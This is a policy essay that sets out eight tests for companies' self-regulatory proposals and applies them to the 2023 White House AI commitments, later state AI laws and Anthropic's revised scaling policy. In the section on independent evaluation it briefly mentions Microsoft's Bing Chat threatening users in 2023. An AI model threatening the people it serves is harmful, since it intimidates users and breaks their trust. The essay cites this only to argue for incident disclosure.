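
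## Eight tests for a company's policy proposal

A legislator who receives a company's draft bill can ask why the company wants it and whether it would work. The first answer is often a poor guide to the second, because a company can propose a good rule for profit and honest people can campaign for a bad one.

The economist Bruce Yandle spent part of the 1970s reviewing proposed regulations for the American government. He expected businesses to welcome his attempts to remove costly rules, but some were afraid of losing them. He explained this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers support them because they sell more when legal sellers are closed.

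Commercial supporters mostly care about a rule's details. Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), points out that bootleggers would support a ban on Sunday sales but not on Sunday drinking. His best example is a 1977 American law that made every new coal-fired power plant install expensive scrubbers to clean its smoke, even if it burned low-sulphur coal. Producers of high-sulphur coal were delighted, because low-sulphur coal lost much of its advantage. Most environmental groups were also pleased, although the rule was a wasteful way to clean the air.

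The chemical company DuPont is an example of the opposite. In the 1980s it broke with other producers and lobbied for tighter limits on chlorofluorocarbons (Denicolò 2008, *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*). DuPont held patents on substitutes and gained much market power from the limits. But the limits were still good policy, because chlorofluorocarbons were destroying the ozone layer.

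Yandle wrote that once people know the theory, they seem to find bootleggers and Baptists everywhere. If so, a bill's commercial support is weak evidence of whether the bill is good, though it is a reason to read the details closely.

Motives matter more when a proposal leaves more to the company's discretion. A tax raises the same money whether or not the company likes it, while the effect of a promise to behave responsibly depends almost entirely on whether the company means it.

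### What a company's behaviour says about its sincerity

Here, a sincere company is one that would keep a promise when it became inconvenient, and a strategic company is one that makes the promise mainly to avoid stronger rules. Real companies are usually a mixture, but the distinction makes the reasoning easier to follow.

Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, describes how analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) experimented with a formula for updating their beliefs:

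*revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio compares how probable a piece of evidence is under two explanations. Here, it is the share of sincere companies that have a given feature divided by the share of strategic companies that have it. If the shares are nearly equal, the feature is almost no help in telling the two kinds of company apart. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a guide for intelligence analysts, compares such evidence to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness they have.

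The table uses invented numbers for 100 sincere and 100 strategic companies, so a company picked at random starts with even odds of being sincere.

| Feature | Sincere companies with it | Strategic companies with it | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a company with it is sincere | Chance that a company without it is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a statement of its principles | 95 | 90 | 1.06 | 51% | 33% |
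| Agrees to pay fines for breaches that outside auditors find | 60 | 10 | 6 | 86% | 31% |

Of the 185 companies that publish principles, 95 (51%) are sincere, compared with 50% of all 200 companies, so a legislator learns almost nothing from reading the principles. Of the 70 companies that accept the fines, 60 (86%) are sincere. Not publishing principles is quite informative, since nearly every company publishes them. Only 5 of the 15 that don't (33%) are sincere.

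Several pieces of evidence can be weaker than they seem if they share a cause. If a company had two unrelated features, each with a likelihood ratio of 6, the odds would rise to 36 to 1, or about 97%. But if one decision by the company's lawyers produced both features, the second would add nothing and the chance would remain 86%. Zlotnick calls this nonindependence.

Evidence also goes out of date. Zlotnick's example is the Soviet Union's public assurance in the summer of 1962 that its military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Even an analyst who trusted the Soviet leaders would not have treated this as a permanent promise, because governments change their minds. Companies do too, especially when they get new executives or investors.

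### Why an expensive gesture may prove little

A costly signal is an act that a sincere party is more willing to take than an insincere one because of the sacrifice it requires. Even a very expensive act may not meet this definition.

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explained why with an example about education. Some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, but employers can't tell them apart. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The more productive workers will study, because they end up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 instead of 1. The less productive ones won't, because they would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Employers can then tell the two groups apart, even if nobody learned anything useful. If education cost everyone the same, both groups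 would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it.

A company's donation to safety research doesn't show whether the company is sincere. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that being believed is worth £50 million to a sincere company and £80 million to a strategic one, which has more to lose from a strict law. Both would donate £40 million, and any donation large enough to deter the strategic company would already have deterred the sincere one.

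A fine of £10 million for each breach works much better. If the sincere company expects one breach and the strategic company expects ten, the fines would cost them £10 million and £100 million. Only the sincere company would agree to this, unless the strategic company planned to behave well to avoid the fines, which would suit the legislator just as well.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply similar reasoning to states, asking how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They doubt that spending money in advance would help, because an aggressive state would gain more than a restrained one from being trusted. Penalties that depend on later behaviour are more promising, but they must exceed the gains from breaking the promise. Those gains may grow as AI becomes more powerful.

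Patell and Guest take their four kinds of cost from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. A party can bear a cost immediately, bear it in instalments, bear it only if it breaks its word, or bear it immediately and recover part of it by keeping its word. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the same four kinds to AI companies and governments. It places a public commitment to test AI models in the third kind, where a company bears the cost only if it backs down. Even then, the company bears that cost only if somebody notices the broken commitment and is able and willing to punish it.

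### The eight tests

The alcohol and gambling cases suggest eight tests for a company's proposal, whether it is a voluntary commitment or a draft law.

| Test | Question to ask | Documents that help to answer it | Mainly judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Additionality | What would change that would not have changed anyway? | Earlier policies, product plans, existing legal duties | The proposal |
| 2. Cost | What does the company give up, after counting what it gains? | Accounts by product, statements to investors | The proposer |
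| 3. Target | What number must the company reach, by when, and measured how? | The text, baseline data, the method of calculation | The proposal |
| 4. Control | Who can change the rule, and who looks for breaches? | Amendment procedures, old versions, complaint records | The proposal |
| 5. Evaluation | Who measures the results, and who can cut off their money? | Funding agreements, research contracts, analysis plans | The proposal |
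| 6. Competition | What happens if a rival ignores the rule? | Membership lists, market shares, exit clauses | The proposal |
| 7. Displacement | Which stronger rule would this replace or delay? | Bill texts, consultation responses, records of meetings | The proposal |
| 8. Consistency | Do private lobbying and past predictions match public statements? | Lobbying registers, submissions, old forecasts | The proposer |

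Tests 2 and 8 assess the company more than its proposal. They matter most for voluntary promises, and much less for a law that a public body would enforce. Some of the other tests also provide evidence about the company, since a company that intends to comply has less to fear from an outside auditor.

### Test 1: additionality

Under England's Responsibility Deal, companies had already done or started 65% of the activities in their alcohol plans. To check whether a promise is new, a legislator can ask what the company had published on the subject before it made its offer. A brewer passes if it promises to weaken a popular lager it had no earlier plans to change, but fails if it promises to print a label it agreed to print years ago.

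The test can be unfair to companies that acted early, because they have less left to add. It can also make a law look less useful than it is. If a bill requires every company to do what the most careful one already does, competitors may have to change a lot even though the careful company changes nothing.

### Test 2: cost to the company

The British bookmakers' code fails this test because players could dismiss its alerts, so the alerts put little income at risk. An offer to cut the maximum bet to £2 would have passed easily.

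A company can also gain from a rule that raises its costs, if the rule raises its rivals' costs more. In Denicolò's model, one firm can use a cleaner technology more cheaply than its rival. The first firm adopts the technology before it has to, which suggests to the government that a strict rule would be affordable. The government then imposes the rule on both firms. With one set of numbers from the paper, the rule raises the first firm's profit by 56% and cuts its rival's by 75%.

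Denicolò thinks something like this may have happened in California, where the oil company Arco developed a cleaner petrol and then supported strict fuel standards that the industry's trade body opposed. The strict rule may still be worth having, but in some versions of the model the firm's early adoption misleads the government into regulating when it shouldn't. A legislator therefore needs to know what a measure would cost the company's competitors as well as the company.

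A measure can also fail this test and work very well, as the gradual salt cuts in British food did.

### Test 3: a measurable target fixed in advance

Hawkins and McCambridge reproduce the wording of the Responsibility Deal's alcohol pledges. In one, companies promised certain labels on "over 80% of products on shelf (by December 2013)". That pledge passes the test because anyone could count the labels. In another, companies promised "simple and consistent information" in pubs and said they would "explore" with health bodies how to communicate the harms of drinking. This second pledge had no number or date, so nobody could have shown that a pub chain had broken it.

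The text should fix the starting point and the method of calculation, as well as a number and a date. The pledge to remove a billion units of alcohol had both a number and a date, but the Department of Health changed how it calculated the result after the pledge had begun.

A precise target can still measure the wrong thing. American distillers' audience limit is exact to a tenth of a percentage point, but it doesn't cap the number of children who see an advertisement. Some useful duties, such as reporting serious accidents promptly, are hard to express as a number. For these, a clear definition and a deadline are enough.

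### Test 4: who can change the rule and who counts breaches

American brewers lowered their violation rate by deleting a guideline, and the distillers' trade body counted only breaches that drew complaints. A legislator should therefore ask for every past version of a code and find out whether anyone looks for breaches that nobody has complained about.

British broadcast advertising passes this test, because Ofcom has to approve major changes to the code and can act against broadcasters. A code fails if companies can rewrite it whenever they like and their own executives decide which complaints to uphold.

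Whether a rule change is suspicious depends on who made it and whether it made the rule stricter. The Food Standards Agency, for example, tightened its salt targets. Outside monitors can also be too severe, especially when a code is vague enough to be read in several ways.

### Test 5: independent, securely funded evaluation

The bookmakers' code looked encouraging in an evaluation based on their own data, but not when a research institute added a comparison group.

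An evaluator passes if the company can't cut its funding, choose its questions or delay its report. British gambling research now comes closer to passing because a compulsory levy pays for it. *Benchmarking Food and Beverage Companies on Obesity Prevention and Nutrition Policies*, which covers an Australian project, also suggests that a separate organisation deal with the companies and an independent committee oversee the research. The bookmakers' Senet Group fails because it judged its slogan by its own surveys.

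Independence doesn't guarantee good research, and some company-funded studies are good, including several that embarrassed the gambling companies paying for them.

Even an independent evaluator needs information about the company's failures. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* gives the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what caused them. An evaluator who sees only what a company chooses to release could honestly reach a conclusion that is far too favourable.

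### Test 6: survival when a competitor does not comply

The American distillers abandoned their broadcast ban largely because competing brewers had never joined it. A promise fails this test if keeping it would become very expensive once a competitor refused to join. A licence condition that applies to every company in the market passes.

In cases between these extremes, a legislator can check how much of the market has signed up and whether companies may leave when others do. A clause that releases everyone if one rival misbehaves makes this problem explicit, but it lets the least responsible company undo the whole agreement.

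A promise that lasts for decades before it collapses, as the distillers' did, may still have been worth having. An industry-wide agreement can also be a way to restrict competition, and Yandle warns that companies often want uniform rules for this reason.

### Test 7: whether it displaces a stronger rule

English ministers dropped minimum pricing for alcohol in 2013 but kept a deal based on companies' voluntary pledges. The Institute of Alcohol Studies, which had refused to sign the deal, concluded that it "appears to have obstructed more meaningful initiatives". Such a claim is hard to prove about any one decision, but experiments show how the effect could occur.

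In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials. When companies adopted fairly modest environmental programmes, all three groups became less inclined to seek much stricter laws. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. Broad membership helps a voluntary code pass the test on competition, but it may also make the code better at preventing a law.

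*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) found in two other studies that corporate announcements can increase support for legislation, depending on people's political views. This may not conflict with what Malhotra and colleagues found. Those two studies covered laws requiring what companies had already adopted, such as cage-free eggs, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about stricter laws. A voluntary measure could make people more willing to write it into law but less interested in going further.

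A company passes this test if it supports the stronger rule in writing, or if its draft bill leaves stronger state laws in place. It fails if it offers a voluntary measure on condition that legislators drop a bill.

Sometimes a voluntary code doesn't displace a stronger rule. A broad ban on American liquor advertising, for example, would probably not have survived in court. *Healthy people and healthy profits?* adds that where governments enforce laws badly, companies may comply better with voluntary measures. A weak code can also be a first step if governments continue to threaten legislation, as Magnusson and Reeve recommend.

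### Test 8: whether private lobbying and past predictions match public statements

British bookmakers forecast far more job losses from the £2 limit than occurred. In 2019 the gambling industry called Britain "highly successful" at suppressing the black market, but a year later it warned that this black market was a threat.

A company passes if it publishes what it sends to legislators, says publicly when it disagrees with its trade body, and has made specific forecasts that turned out roughly right. It fails if it praises a bill in public while lobbying privately to remove the bill's important provisions. Lobbying registers often list the bill but not what the lobbyist said, so legislators may have to ask one another what a company has told them.

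Inconsistency can be innocent, since companies learn things and change their minds, and a trade body may speak for members who disagree. A wrong prediction can also be sincere, as when Scottish police officers expected minimum pricing to increase theft. A poor record is a reason to check a company's next forecast carefully, but it is not evidence of whether the rule would work.

### Why the results should not become a score

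Ranking proposals by the number of tests they pass can give the same score to proposals with very different effects. For example, a proposal that fails only the test on cost would score seven out of eight, yet it could be a cheap and effective law, like a binding version of Britain's salt targets. A proposal that fails only the test on displacement would get the same score, but it could be an excellent voluntary code that persuades legislators to drop a law that would have done far more good.

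The tests also overlap, so adding up the results can count the same weakness twice. For example, a company that controls a code's wording often controls its evaluation too. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* warns against counting points in favour, because people can make a long list of evidence to fit almost any reasonable explanation. A few items that fit only one explanation are much more useful.

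A more useful question is which failures an amendment could fix. Legislators can add a deadline, an outside auditor or a clause protecting state laws. They can respond to a company's record of bad predictions, which no amendment can change, by giving the company less discretion.

### Passing the tests on paper

A company that knew these tests could pass many of them without doing much good. It could delay a planned improvement until after it made a promise, so that the improvement looked new. It could choose a target it already expected to meet, or hire an independent evaluator to answer a harmless question. It could also let its trade body oppose a stronger bill while staying silent itself.

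Some companies in the Responsibility Deal may have done something similar when they reported new low-alcohol products as progress, even though people could keep drinking as much of the old ones.

A company can also agree with the tests without committing to anything. When researchers proposed standards for self-regulation by food companies, PepsiCo replied that several of the suggestions had merit, according to *The role and challenges of the food industry in addressing chronic disease*. The reply may have been sincere, but a company with no intention of changing could have written the same one.

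A feature also becomes weaker evidence of sincerity if strategic companies learn to imitate it. In the earlier example, 60% of sincere companies and 10% of strategic ones accepted fines for breaches. If 50% of strategic companies accepted them because they had found an auditor who rarely reported breaches, the chance that a company accepting the fines was sincere would fall from 86% to 55%. Legislators should therefore look at what the auditor has found and how much companies have paid in fines.

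Companies can also turn the tests against rules they dislike by demanding proof of benefits that nobody could have measured yet. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* shows how similar such demands can sound by printing statements about tobacco in 1965, climate change in 1990 and AI in 2024, and inviting readers to guess which is which. The similarity doesn't show that the demand about AI was wrong. But when evidence is missing because companies hold it, the paper recommends rules that would reveal it, and a legislator can support such rules before anyone has proved how large the danger is.

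### What nobody has tested

Nobody has checked whether these eight tests predict which proposals will work. They come from a small number of alcohol and gambling cases, so they naturally fit those cases. Bryden and colleagues' review of voluntary agreements gives some separate support for clear targets and independent monitoring, but there is much less evidence for the consistency test.

To check whether the tests work, researchers could collect several dozen old proposals from other industries and remove the companies' names and any mention of what happened next. People who didn't know the outcomes would apply the tests, and the researchers would compare their judgements with the results. Some of the tests would probably turn out to be useless. Until someone runs this study, the tests are best used as a list of questions to ask before a vote.

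## The 2023 White House commitments by AI companies

In July 2023, seven American AI companies made eight voluntary promises to the White House. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The promises appear in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies said they would:

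1. have their own staff and outside experts test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks (known as red-teaming)
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws
5. help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, for instance through watermarks
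6. publish reports on what new models can do, their limitations and their proper uses
7. give priority to research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy
8. use their most advanced AI on problems such as cancer and climate change

The promises about particular models covered only those "more powerful than the current industry frontier", such as models better than GPT-4. A company that stayed slightly behind its best competitor could therefore keep releasing models without having to test them or report on them. In September the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the company's own best. Both versions exempted models already on the market.

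The companies intended to keep the promises until regulation on the same issues came into force, and the White House called the promises "only a first step" towards binding obligations. But the document set no deadlines or penalties, and nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies complied.

### Turning vague promises into questions

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the first comprehensive check of whether companies had kept their promises. They wanted yes-or-no questions, but few of the promises were worded precisely enough to provide them. In the seventh, for example, companies "commit generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. The researchers turned this into four questions, one for each aim, and decided what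 would count as a yes. A company had empowered its trust and safety team if it publicly identified the team and its documents showed that the team had enough resources or authority to deal with risks, and only Google and Inflection met both conditions.

The promise to protect children was harder to judge. Meta got the point for working with two child protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other behaviour contradicted them, but a stricter grader could have interpreted the promise correctly and still denied Meta the point.

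The research team turned the eight promises into 30 questions, which gave 480 answers across the 16 companies. Two researchers answered each question separately, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They disagreed on about a quarter of the answers, largely because the promises were ambiguous, and the whole team then settled those cases.

The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI did best with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, while the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect the first group scored higher because the promises suited their businesses better.

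Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Their average score was 17% according to the paper's abstract, but 23% according to its detailed table. Palantir has all three security points in the table, but the paper's introduction lists it among the companies with none. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a promise. It doesn't show that the company broke it. Only the sixth promise required companies to publish anything. A company could guard its model weights extremely well and say nothing about it, since a detailed description might help a thief. But some disclosure is possible, because OpenAI and Microsoft had described how they control access to their models, and Anthropic had described its programme against insider threats.

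Some promises also made little sense for the companies that signed them. A few signatories barely develop models, so they had few weights to protect. With watermarking, by contrast, companies gained points from a promise that didn't apply to them. Half of the companies made no audio or image models, but the researchers gave them full marks, which were worth four points, as many as Apple earned in total. This raised the average to 92%. Among the companies that did make such models, the average was about 84%, still the best result for any promise.

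The average of 53% therefore reflects real differences in safety practice as well as differences in how much companies publish and what they sell. It is good evidence that the public could not verify much of what the companies had promised, but much weaker evidence of how many promises they broke.

### Whether signing changed anything

Even a score of 100% would not show that signing the commitments caused a company to do anything. In England's Public Health Responsibility Deal, evaluators judged that the deal had clearly prompted only 11% of companies' alcohol activities. Nobody has produced a similar figure for the White House commitments, and Wang and colleagues say it remains unclear whether the companies changed their behaviour.

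There are reasons to expect a low figure. The White House document described thorough red-teaming as "essential for building successful products" and model weights as core intellectual property, so companies would have done some testing and guarded their weights without being asked. All 16 companies also got the point for reporting what their models can do, which is useful advertising.

The commitments' most likely real effect is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. The second promise required companies to establish or join such a forum. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the forum's members later agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. In February 2026 the forum reported that they had done so, but it did not say which companies had shared what. The timing suggests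 that the promises helped bring the forum about, although the founders may have been planning one already.

The White House could have made this much easier to study by asking each company to list its existing practices when it signed. Wang and colleagues suggest a report six months later on what each company had done about each promise. With both documents, researchers could at least have separated new practices from old ones.

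### The Seoul commitments and the 2026 scorecard

In May 2024, 16 companies made further promises at an international summit in Seoul. This group was more international than the White House one and included Samsung, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai). The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others joined later. The central promise was to publish a safety framework for severe risks. This was easier to check than most of the White House promises because anyone can see whether a company has published one.

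Two years later, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks, while Mistral and Z.ai had not. These seven were the Seoul signatories among the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute examined.

The institute also asked seven experts to grade the nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Wang and colleagues, who had scored OpenAI at 83%, gave credit for meeting a minimum standard, while the experts judged whether a company's practices were good enough. OpenAI's C therefore doesn't mean that it had become less safe since the earlier score.

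The grades depend heavily on the experts' opinions, since each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute is also a campaigning organisation. Its indicators include two things a company could reasonably decline to do: answer the institute's own survey, and endorse a statement, backed by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence.

Two of the findings depend less on opinion. The institute could not assess how well companies protect their model weights because they rarely disclose enough, so the public still can't check whether a promise made three years earlier has been kept. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous.

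### What the states made binding

California turned several of the promises into law in September 2025 with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The table matches the White House promises with the duties in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the law. The heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

| White House promise | Average score, end of 2024 | Duty for large developers in California |
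|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 35% | Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and how far outsiders took part |
| 2. Sharing information | 53% | Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days |
| 3. Protecting model weights | 23% (17% in the abstract) | Publish and follow a policy for securing unreleased weights |
| 4. Rewards for finding flaws | 34% | None |
| 5. Watermarking | 92% | None in this law |
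| 6. Public reports | 64% | Publish a report with each new model |
| 7. Research on societal risks | 55% | None |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | 35% | None |

These duties are narrower than the promises. They cover catastrophic risks, meaning the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so they leave out discrimination and most threats to privacy. They also apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) warned that as training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model may need less computing power. From 2027 a state department will recommend updates each year to the definition of the models covered, but the updates will take effect only if legislators adopt them.

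Within those limits, a large developer has to write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company in this group. But each company writes its own framework, and can change it if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. A company may therefore be able to avoid breaking the law by weakening its framework before doing something the old version ruled out.

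New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new state office can make further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring annual independent audits, which begin in January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The auditors will check whether companies follow their own frameworks (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026), so they should catch violations but may have to pass a company whose framework is weak.

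### Did the promises delay the law or prepare for it?

In California, there is a strong case that voluntary commitments prepared the way for legislation. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said that it "codifies these voluntary commitments" (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*). According to the law's findings, major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not consistently enough to protect the public. Anthropic supported the bill because it would "formalize practices" that leading companies already followed. Without it, the company wrote, competition might push them to cut back on safety and disclosure. Because several companies had already written frameworks, it would have been hard to argue to legislators that writing one was impossible.

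The timing suggests that the commitments may have delayed legislation. More than three years after the first promises, Congress had still passed no law to replace them, though it might not have passed one anyway. In Britain, Politico reported that three of four developers had not yet given the government the access for testing that they had agreed to at an earlier summit. Computer Weekly then asked the government when it would push for mandatory commitments (*16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024). The government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves", an answer it could not have given without the companies' promises.

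Stronger American bills also lost many of their provisions. In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had opposed. The bill would have required outside audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 53 then lost its audit requirement, and its maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, after what the state Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called "opposition concerns".

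This shows that opposition weakened the bills, but not that the White House promises helped weaken them. The parts of Newsom's veto message that the committee quotes don't mention the promises. In the quoted parts of their letter against SB 53, the trade bodies object to the revenue threshold, the penalties and the risk to trade secrets, but don't argue that voluntary promises made the bill unnecessary.

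There is better evidence that New York Governor Kathy Hochul used California's mild law against a stronger bill. New York's legislature had passed a version of the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that Hochul threatened to veto it or replace its whole text with California's. The compromise used much of the California text but kept several of New York's provisions. The promises may therefore have weakened New York's law indirectly, by shaping California's.

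The same could happen nationally. In December 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). If Congress chose the terms of California's SB 53 as that standard and preempted everything stricter, Illinois would lose its audit requirement. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation opposes using SB 53 as the federal standard (*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard*, 2025).

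So far, though, California's law has not stopped other states from going further. Illinois, with support from Anthropic and OpenAI, adopted the audits that California had dropped. The 2023 commitments probably made transparency laws easier to pass. It is much less certain that they also made stricter laws harder to pass, because companies would have lobbied against those laws anyway.

### The eight tests

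The table applies the tests to the White House promises as the companies signed them.

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Additionality | Unknown | Nobody recorded what the companies were already doing |
| 2. Cost | Mostly fails | Companies already had commercial reasons to test products and guard weights |
| 3. Target | Fails | The promises had no numbers or deadlines, and researchers had to write their own questions |
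| 4. Control | Fails | Each company judged its own compliance, and nobody looked for breaches |
| 5. Evaluation | Fails | The promises provided for no evaluation; academics later had to rely on what companies published |
| 6. Competition | Mostly fails | Sixteen companies signed, but xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers did not, and the promises had no answer to that |
| 7. Displacement | Probably passes | The promises were to end when regulation arrived, and California built a law on them |
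| 8. Consistency | Mixed | Some signatories opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic came to support it cautiously and later endorsed SB 53 |

The result on displacement matters most here, because a weak promise does little harm if it leads to a better law. State laws have fixed some of the other failures. They bind every large developer they cover, whether or not it signed a voluntary commitment, and Illinois will add outside auditors. None of these laws sets a minimum standard for how safe a model must be, so protection still depends largely on what companies choose to write in their frameworks.

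## Anthropic's pause commitment and its draft federal bill

State laws now make large AI developers publish safety frameworks, but each company still decides what its framework promises. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, withdrew the most demanding promise in its framework, which was to stop building more capable models if it could not make them safe. It argued that pausing alone would let less careful competitors set the pace. A company in that position has good reason to want a law that binds everyone. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates judged it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

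### The promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the American government's rules for handling dangerous germs. Claude was then at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if, for example, it substantially increased the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe. Before training such a model, Anthropic would have to secure it well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal it. Before releasing it, the company would have to test it thoroughly and find no risk of catastrophe.

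Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models outpaced these safeguards. It added in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government, the company called the pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy.

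Anthropic loosened some details of its pause commitment before 2026. It had promised to define the tests for level 4 before training any level 3 model, but dropped that promise in March 2025. That May it narrowed the level 3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, arguing that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affected the risk. It first applied level 3 safeguards to a model the same month. Despite these changes, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed Anthropic "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, which was the main promise.

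### What replaced the promise

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 24 February separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding standards are now in the second group, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

An appendix keeps a narrower promise to delay, which depends on what competitors are doing:

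- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until it is at least as safe as they are.
- If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

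None of these promises commits Anthropic to a delay when it is in a close race with a careless competitor, which is when a pause would be most expensive. A single careless company is enough to cancel the second promise. After readers asked for clarification, Anthropic added in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it should. This adds no commitment, because every company has that freedom.

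The new version is stronger on disclosure. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals. It will publicly grade its progress toward those goals. It must also get an outside review if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. "Highly capable" means, among other things, that the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Staff can still report breaches anonymously, and an outside firm will check about once a year whether the company followed its own procedures.

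Some later changes made the framework stricter. According to Anthropic's log of revisions, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, gained the power in April to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In September, chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, promising to give a team of outside evaluators continuing access to the company, similar to an employee's, whatever competitors did.

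### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous, the American government had become less interested in AI safety, and one company alone could not provide some of the safeguards that more capable models would need.

Anthropic gave biology as its example of ambiguous risk. Its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models had appeared by the time the trials finished. This difficulty is real, but it is a poor reason to withdraw the pause commitment, because Anthropic had been dealing with it by applying the stricter safeguards whenever it was unsure and could have continued to do so.

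The third reason is much better. Anthropic cited a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable governments was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A promise to pause until it had such protection could have meant stopping for years. Anthropic could have kept the promise and defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet. It rejected that option because doing so would have undermined the policy's purpose, and it said openly that it was making a weaker commitment.

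Competition made the problem worse. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues that if careful companies stop, careless ones will lead the field and the careful ones will be unable to do safety research. That may be true, but nobody has tested how much a pause by one leading company would slow or speed up the others. Following this argument also lets Anthropic do what is most profitable. Anthropic itself says the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

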